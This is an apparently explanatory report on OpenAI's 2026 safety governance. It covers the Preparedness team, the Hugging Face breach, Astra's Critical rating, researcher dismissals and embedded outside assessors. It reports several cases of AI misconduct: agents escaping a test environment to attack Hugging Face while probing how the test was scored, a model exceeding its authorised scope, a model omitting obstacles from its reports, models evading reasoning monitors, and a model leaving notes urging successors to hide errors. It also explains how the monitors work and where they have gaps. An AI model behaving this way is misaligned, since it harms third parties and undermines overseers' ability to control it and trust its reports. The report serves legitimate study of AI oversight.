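The procedure clearly assigns responsibilities but is vague about what level of safety is sufficient. OpenAI sets a target for each safeguard but gives no general figure in the Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on a forum for AI safety researchers, called the 2025 version better organised than the original but objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it would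 have to admit this publicly and remain more careful than the rival.

The 2023 version of the Framework named the Preparedness team and assigned it tasks. The 2025 version assigns the formal duties to the advisory group, the company's leaders and the board, and identifies the developers of the tests only as "our team". OpenAI could therefore break up Preparedness without amending the Framework.

### Three heads of Preparedness

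Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the Preparedness team's first leader. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned him to other research. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had led Facebook's Responsible AI team, became head of Preparedness.

He gave up the post in spring 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team, because he missed hands-on work after years in management. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a company spokesperson said he had been closely involved in preparing the new Framework. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had put "all governance" of safety under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years.

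In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead the team. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet new laws in California and the European Union, still lists the head of Preparedness and the head of safety systems as separate posts. Scandinaro had been in his job for about five months when the team reportedly ended.

None of the three led Preparedness for a full year. It takes time to design a good test for biological weapons and to learn which results executives will accept, so the team described in the Financial Times report had probably lost some of its influence before the summer of 2026. The 2025 consolidation had also moved authority over the rules towards the advisory group.

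### Mark Chen's memo

On 10 July WIRED reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganisation intended to integrate safety with research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Glaese. Glaese, already head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under her.

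Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. According to Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026), his work included tests for dangerous abilities and methods for training models to behave well. He announced his departure after the reorganisation, but the timing does not show whether he objected to the new structure or was leaving for another reason.

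Chen's memo is the clearest evidence of the motive. He wrote that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after shorter intervals. If a company goes from two big releases a year to six, a safety team that waits for a finished model will always be late, which is a reason to bring testers closer to the researchers, as Google did with its responsible-AI staff in 2024.

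The drawback is that Glaese now had to answer for both the research and the tests that could delay it. But she came from alignment, so she had a background in safety. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, she reports to Chen. This is plausible, since he runs research, but unconfirmed. If it is right, a warning from the safety teams has to go through two research managers before it reaches Sam Altman, the chief executive.

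Other experienced staff left at about the same time. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* noted that Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, had announced his resignation four days earlier. Axios reported that Agarwal also left in July. OpenAI rotates the chair of its advisory group, so she may no longer have chaired it when she left. Axios also reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had previously helped develop Facebook's method for measuring fairness, had left by mid-August after less than a year.

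### Whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in mid-August that OpenAI had closed the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject, with one senior person responsible for biological risks, for example, and another for cybersecurity. According to TNW's summary of the report, nobody appeared to have lost their job. Scandinaro stayed at the company to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

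OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) and TNW carried the same statement, in which OpenAI said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its own article.

Both sides therefore accept that different people lead the work on different risks, and disagree only about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's statement does not address Scandinaro's reported move to a narrower task. The move is important evidence because it would leave the team with either a new leader or none.

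The reported facts suggest that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team. OpenAI still uses the name, but it identified no head of Preparedness, only a head of safety with several other duties. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Jain may have taken over the team herself, and its members may still meet, share results and write one report on each model. OpenAI could settle most of the argument by saying who is now head of Preparedness, a post it listed in its governance document two months before the reported closure.

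The denial corrects one part of TNW's story, the claim that responsibility had passed to people "inside the teams shipping the product". If the research leaders report to Jain, they are still part of the safety organisation, and OpenAI has not left product managers to test their own models. But Jain reports to Glaese, so the work is closer to research than it was before July.

The reported reason for the change was "streamlining" as OpenAI prepared to go public. TNW linked this to Altman telling staff to focus on the main ChatGPT business and drop "side quests". That instruction led OpenAI to close Sora, its video app, but there is no evidence that Altman considered Preparedness a side quest. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, told the Financial Times that the company was putting products ahead of safety. He said much the same when he resigned in 2024 and now works for a competitor,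 so his comment adds little about what happened in July.

Readers who look up the story may not learn that OpenAI denied it. Articles published before the denial, such as *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), could not include it. TNW added the denial above its original article, which it left unchanged, and acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. In September, the summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, still presented the closure as fact and did not mention OpenAI's response. The entry is labelled as written by an AI system. These pages all repeat a single newspaper report, so they do not add to the evidence.

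### The Hugging Face breach

The merger and the reported closure came shortly before and after the worst known security failure at OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | News of the merger and Heidecke's departure |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| End of July | OpenAI closes Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |
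| 7 August | OpenAI announces that its Astra model may be Critical in cybersecurity and pauses some work on it |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes further pauses and denies closing Preparedness |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases it as GPT-6 Astra |

The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which a model must turn known security flaws into working attacks. They got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It found that these agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

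OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run or experiment in which a model could use tools. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company added that the protections on its public products would probably have prevented the attack. If so, the weak point was the research environment, while much of the Preparedness Framework concerns models that are about to leave that environment. The Framework did require safeguards before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking, but a test run may not count as that kind of use.

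### The August pauses

After the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

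OpenAI separately restricted work on Astra, a model that had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

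OpenAI also created a procedure for stopping a model while it is running. Detectors monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine what the model has written and done. The most serious warnings go to safety, security and research staff. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that a warning is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models.

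This power to interrupt a single experiment is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power over a release, because staff can interrupt the model before debating the decision, whereas the group has to persuade the company's leaders. But it depends on the detectors detecting a problem, and OpenAI has not explained who can order the work to resume when safety and research staff disagree.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a response to the breach. The Astra results partly support this, since they would have required stricter rules anyway. But the breach clearly played a large part, because OpenAI had not monitored all of its research before the attack and stopped some of the affected work immediately afterwards.

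### How OpenAI judged Astra

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. It had released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity only that February. The evidence in *Path to Astra* came from automated tests and from experts:

- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks for known flaws.
- The model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
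- With experts directing the assessment, it created an attack on a well-defended browser that took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer.
- It combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

OpenAI nevertheless decided that its safeguards were sufficient for release, but at first it restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, a large improvement on Sol's 59 percent. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, and other layers of protection would have had to catch those.

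The company also recreated part of the Hugging Face incident by giving the models very hard or impossible tasks, with the surrounding security systems as bait. Sol targeted those systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to try. The new monitoring relies partly on that reasoning, so Astra was also harder to monitor.

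Taken literally, the Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let some Astra work continue under its new controls. It may have thought that those controls met the standard the Framework required, or that the rule did not apply until it had confirmed the Critical rating. The second explanation is weak, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating earlier models as over a threshold when the company could not rule out that they were.

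OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, eleven days after its warning about Astra, it was still promising a revision. It therefore appears to have worked out what a Critical model required while preparing one for release. The controls may have been good, but OpenAI had not set beforehand the standard they had to meet.

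### Why the order of events settles so little

The merger had only just become public when the attack began, so the gaps in monitoring and isolation had almost certainly existed for longer. By every account, the Preparedness team was also still in place. The timing therefore doesn't support the conclusion that OpenAI lost control of its agents because it had weakened its safety teams. The breach may even be evidence against the old arrangement, although other staff were probably responsible for securing the research systems.

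The reported closure came after the breach, and about a week after the closure OpenAI slowed its most advanced model. This is some evidence that the company could still act on a bad test result. But members of the old team had probably designed many of the tests and may have run some of them, so the warning about Astra is weak evidence about the tests that separate leaders will design.

Astra was also an easy case, one that almost any reviewer would have raised the alarm about. It had a perfect score on one hacking test and had broken into a well-defended browser, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company.

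A harder case would be a model that is strong at hacking without being Critical and can also work alone for days. A cybersecurity specialist might find the hacking results manageable, while a colleague who studies self-improving AI finds no sign that the model can automate research. Both could be right about their own subject, but the Framework warns that a model that can both hack and work alone might escape OpenAI's controls and make every other risk harder to manage. Somebody therefore has to consider the two results together, which was a natural job for the head of Preparedness. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, it presumably falls to Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

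OpenAI's formal rules on releases did not visibly change with the merger. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, says that a model must pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can. These decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The wording is looser than the Framework's, which makes the group responsible for assessing every release the policy covers. It leaves open whether the group still assesses every such release, though a blog post may just be less precise than a policy.

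TNW pointed out in August that OpenAI had not said who decided to slow Astra. The company has since described the tests and safeguards at length, but its announcements of the Critical rating and the release do not give the advisory group's recommendation. It is therefore unclear whether the 27 days between the first warning and the release were as long a delay as the group wanted.

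## OpenAI's safety staff and outside assessors, September to December 2026

Less than three months after OpenAI's safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, news broke that the company had dropped a planned release because of its own test results. At about the same time, it dismissed three safety researchers who had pressed it to be more cautious. In November it agreed to let staff from four outside organisations examine its models from inside the company.

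### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. For example, an agent with this fault that was asked to repair one program might also change the settings of another to make the repair easier.

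The decision is good evidence that a bad test result could still stop a release after OpenAI put safety and research under the same vice president, but weaker evidence that the safety staff had much influence. They may have asked for a delay and won the argument against colleagues who wanted to go ahead. Or product managers may have read the results and cancelled the launch themselves, since few customers would pay for an agent that ignores its instructions, and another incident like the July breach of Hugging Face would have been very damaging. It is unclear which happened, or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended.

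OpenAI later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes the main findings of the model's system card. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, and it was the company's first publicly released model rated High for speeding up AI research. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

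Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting some of these results plainly, but argued that similar scores meant the company was losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. He quotes comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved model, so they do not show how far OpenAI had corrected the fault that stopped the October release.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company's safety tests now feed into research. Staff track warnings of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a training run. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for faults that its standard tests miss. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

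Such early warnings are the main benefit to expect from merging safety with research, but OpenAI acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI does not explain who decides if safety staff and researchers disagree, either here or in its procedure for interrupting a running model.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency and system cards, has also left OpenAI and published an essay in The Atlantic. His work concerned what the company told outsiders about its tests, so his departure alone does not indicate a change in who could stop a model.

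### The dismissal of three researchers

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face breach. All three wanted OpenAI to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning, because staff read that reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information published a story about a new technique in Astra, and within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face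 investigation.

The security staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denied leaking anything to The Information.

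The researchers said OpenAI had given each of them a different reason:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he received no details and nothing in writing, and added, "talking to METR was my job."
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. He told the Journal that he had shared a proposal on monitoring with Greenblatt, but only after getting permission to discuss it and removing confidential information.
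- Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes her explanation that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI gave a more general explanation in a statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

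The researchers had published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees the day before. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they denied being the source for The Information's story and said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, to preserve its ability to monitor models, and to let safety staff keep talking openly with outside experts. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with these recommendations.

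OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, so outsiders do not know what information the company believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. If the Signal messages are gone, neither side can use them as evidence.

A company that has lost secrets has good reason to investigate, and employment law and privacy may limit what OpenAI can say. But Understanding AI pointed out that a company would also have strong reasons to deny punishing critics if it had done so, so the denial is weak evidence. OpenAI may also have found a real breach and treated it more severely because the people involved were critics. The same uncertainty applies to Google's dismissal of Margaret Mitchell in 2021. It would help to know what the other employees questioned about the leak had done, and whether they kept their jobs.

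OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in 2024 over an alleged leak. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Aschenbrenner said the company had told him exactly what he had done wrong, and that this made OpenAI look worse. OpenAI may have learned from this to give fewer details in 2026.

### How dismissals affect a team that stays in place

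The dismissals removed people whose knowledge and contacts mattered to the work, though no team closed and no reporting line changed. Korbak knew what METR had asked for during its investigation and where METR's access had been too narrow. A successor can take over his duties in a day but may need months to learn this.

Dismissals can also change how the remaining staff behave. Suppose a researcher knows that a monitoring program skips one kind of experiment, and an outside assessor asks her over lunch whether it covers everything. Before October she might have answered at once, but now she is unsure whether the answer counts as sensitive information, so she asks her manager, who asks a lawyer. The assessor's contract ends before anyone replies, and the fault stays hidden even though the team has the same leader and budget as before.

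Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. Responding to such claims, OpenAI said that its staff argue about safety every day and that the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith.

Nobody has measured this chilling effect. An anonymous survey could show whether employees feel less free to speak, but only if it could be compared with a similar survey from before the dismissals. Counting reported concerns would be less reliable, because the number might fall if staff became afraid or if OpenAI fixed its problems.

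The researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would take little effort to write and would help whatever the truth about the dismissals, because employees who know the limits are less likely to break them by accident or to keep quiet about things they are allowed to discuss.

### What OpenAI agreed with the assessors

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. One principle, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

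The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to withdraw from such work, but on 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI said the assessments would support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and technology companies.

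The organisations have quite different tasks:

| Organisation | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, monitoring records and approved employees |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of its behaviour and monitoring records |
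| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings to help monitor training and correct faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, in Goodfire's words |

Apollo's task is the broadest of the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes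 advising its successors to hide errors from users.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than what METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The two organisations also planned a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but had not agreed on its scope.

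Goodfire's role is closest to a contractor's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Its work may well make the models safer, but it is not designed to give the public an independent judgement. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire turned down.

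Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's staff will have six weeks of access from early December. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest.

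### What the assessors can publish

Transluce controls the conclusions of its report, but OpenAI will see the report first and can ask for redactions of trade secrets and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers whether redactions seriously affected its findings, and will publish a record of what access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so from a research environment. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on a public model but failed on a more capable internal one, it could publicly describe only the success. The full findings will go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay a release. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, but its agreement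 gives it no power to stop a model.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from them, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how the missing evidence affects its conclusions.

Apollo faces a stricter rule on what employees tell it. If an engineer says that managers ignored three warnings about a model, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps by finding the warnings in company records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it can also keep true accounts from the public when there is no written record.

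These terms are better than those of an earlier pilot in one respect, because Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when something important is missing. In the pilot, between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

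### The promise of employee-level access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. A researcher at OpenAI can follow discussions on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, and ask a colleague in another group why an experiment failed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could use Slack and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. She said such conversations matter: "They help you find your blind spots."

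Even Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo, its staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This gives employees a clear procedure, which the dismissed researchers had asked for. But a worried employee outside the approved group cannot confide in an assessor without the company knowing, which is a strong deterrent so soon after the dismissals.

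Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued that OpenAI had too much control over staff and access to call the assessments independent. That is too sweeping, because controlling access is different from controlling conclusions, and Apollo and Transluce can both publish unfavourable findings. But OpenAI's control can still shape the results, because an assessor who sees only one training run can report on it accurately and miss a worse problem in the next.

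Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the four organisations were good choices, but noted that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni said that during his last week at OpenAI he had watched outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

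OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a set process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

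The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with small pilots, especially when a leaked model design could be worth billions to a competitor. It does not fully explain why the agreements fall short of the pledge, since Anthropic had announced in October that it would give METR employee-like access, except to secrets such as model designs. OpenAI has not yet met Altman's pledge, although the pilots could lead to arrangements that do.

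Transluce's next assessment should give an early indication. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry it out over about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models, deeper access to the alignment tests, and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model.

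## Separate teams or embedded staff: the arguments and the evidence

Companies that break up a central safety or responsible-AI team usually say the work will be stronger inside the groups that build products and models. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI gave versions of this explanation, and Google gave a similar one when it moved its responsible-AI researchers to DeepMind in 2024. The explanation is partly right, because embedded staff can do some things a central team cannot, but they are badly placed to challenge their own managers.

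### What embedded staff can do better

An embedded specialist hears about problems sooner. If her group is planning a chatbot for teenagers that remembers every conversation, she can object to the memory feature while it is still a sketch and dropping it means losing an afternoon's work. A central reviewer who first sees the chatbot two weeks before launch has to ask the engineers to remove something that already works. The embedded specialist also knows the system well enough to suggest a fix the engineers will accept. And she can influence decisions that nobody submits for review, such as which conversations to use as training data.

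The evidence for involving ethics staff early is fairly good. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, four of whom worked in machine learning without a responsible-AI role, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Ethics staff described good experiences when product teams consulted them at the design stage, but teams more often came to them after training a model, which led to a rush before launch. Several interviewees wanted company leaders to make early reviews compulsory. A central team could carry out those reviews, so this remedy does not depend on embedding staff.

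*Making the Right Thing* (2025) studied an even earlier stage, when practitioners were choosing between ideas for AI products. They often gave priority to ethical risks in their discussions, and rejected some ideas mainly for ethical reasons. Rejecting an idea is easier before anyone has spent money on it or promised a launch date.

Embedding also reduces the time people spend waiting for help. *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) studied two teams at a large Norwegian financial company through 18 interviews, ten days of observation in each team and ten meetings. Data scientists stopped being internal consultants and became full members of the team building an AI system. After that, the team depended less on outsiders. However, the data scientists' job was to help finish the product, and a safety specialist sometimes has to argue against finishing it.

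Central teams also have too few people to examine everything. A director whom Ali and colleagues call Siva had never consulted his company's fairness team. "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products," he said. He was probably right, but he also denied ever noticing an ethical problem shortly before or after a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in algorithms from his part of the company. His case supports giving product groups more specialists, but not relying on them to judge themselves.

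A central team may also lose touch with the engineers. TNW warned in an article on OpenAI's Preparedness team that such a team can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on". Practitioners in *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization* (2026), a case study of companies adopting AI in software development, had a similar worry about central AI teams in general. They preferred central standards that each team would apply itself.

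That compromise depends on whether staff use what the central team provides. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) found that central teams often supplied tools and templates without requiring anyone to use them. Staff were more likely to use the ones built into software they already worked with.

### What a central team can do better

An embedded specialist usually reports to a manager who has a product to launch. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* gives the clearest evidence of how this affects the work. Rumman Chowdhury, who later led Twitter's META team, wrote the paper with three colleagues. It draws on 26 interviews conducted in late 2019 at 19 organisations, mostly in the United States. Practitioners inside product teams said they often had to describe their work in terms of standard business measures, such as clicks, new users and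 the rate at which customers left. A specialist who persuaded her team to drop a feature that kept lonely people talking for hours would probably make those figures worse, and her appraisal might suffer.

More recent research suggests this problem has persisted. Deng and colleagues found many studies in which responsible-AI staff had to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Some practitioners could make only superficial checks for bias, even though they knew how to do deeper ones.

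A manager outside the product group can protect a specialist who brings bad news. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had started the ethics work at his previous company but left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if a serious problem appeared near a launch. But a separate reporting line helps only if somebody senior will use it. A former ethics worker at a large technology company said sometimes no vice president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch.

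A central team can also notice patterns across products. Suppose three product groups use the same model, and each finds that its AI agent ignores a permission check about once in 10,000 tasks. Each group may dismiss this as a rare fault in its own software. A team that sees all three results will suspect the model and want to know what happens when customers give it a million tasks a day.

Some expertise is also hard to divide among product groups. A company may need a virologist for only six weeks of testing on each major model, so no single product group would hire one. A central team can employ her all year and let her improve the tests between releases. If the company moves her to a product group, her new manager may fill the rest of her time with other work. More than half of the people interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* worked on responsible AI alone, with no team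 to continue the work if they left.

Finally, outsiders and employees can hold a named team responsible for a missed test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind made this harder. One version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that might review decisions, but the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The company's published rules therefore gave outsiders less information about who was in charge even before Google moved its responsibility team to global affairs in 2026.

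A central team is not automatically independent, since a company can make it report to the head of products. Embedded staff can have some independence if a safety manager sets their pay and priorities. They then have two bosses, and the product group may stop inviting them to meetings if it sees them as inspectors. This arrangement still offers more protection than Microsoft, Meta or OpenAI described when they announced that staff would move closer to development.

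### The three lines of defence

The three lines of defence is a model of risk management that became popular in banking after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It gives the people who take a risk, the people who challenge them and the people who check the whole system different jobs. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied it to AI companies. Safety teams fit into it roughly as follows:

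| Line | Who belongs to it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, with their embedded safety staff | Build the system and manage its risks |
| Second | A central safety or risk team | Give the first line expert help, monitor its work and challenge it |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and report to the board |

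Suppose an AI agent answers a company's email. An embedded tester finds that it obeys instructions hidden in incoming messages, and she helps the engineers retrain it. The central team thinks her 200 test messages are too few and adds attacks that worked on another product. Months later, an internal auditor compares the records and finds that both teams tested an older version than the one customers received. He reports this to the board because the managers who made the mistake may not want to.

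The model helps explain why moving safety staff into product groups can do harm even if none of them leaves the company. The move shifts them from the second line to the first, so a company could double its embedded staff and still have nobody whose job is to challenge a product manager's decision.

Schuett argued that AI companies should generally avoid assigning the second line to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as responsible for managing risk. He preferred that large technology companies extend the duties of their existing risk departments to cover this role. His advice suits a research group such as Google's Ethical AI team, but it suits OpenAI's Preparedness team less well because OpenAI set that team up to measure severe risks and report them to an internal committee.

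The model has well-known weaknesses. Staff in the second line may adopt the attitudes of the profit-seekers around them, or may lack the skills to question the first line's work. They may also not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. And if three groups share responsibility for a risk, each may assume that another is handling it.

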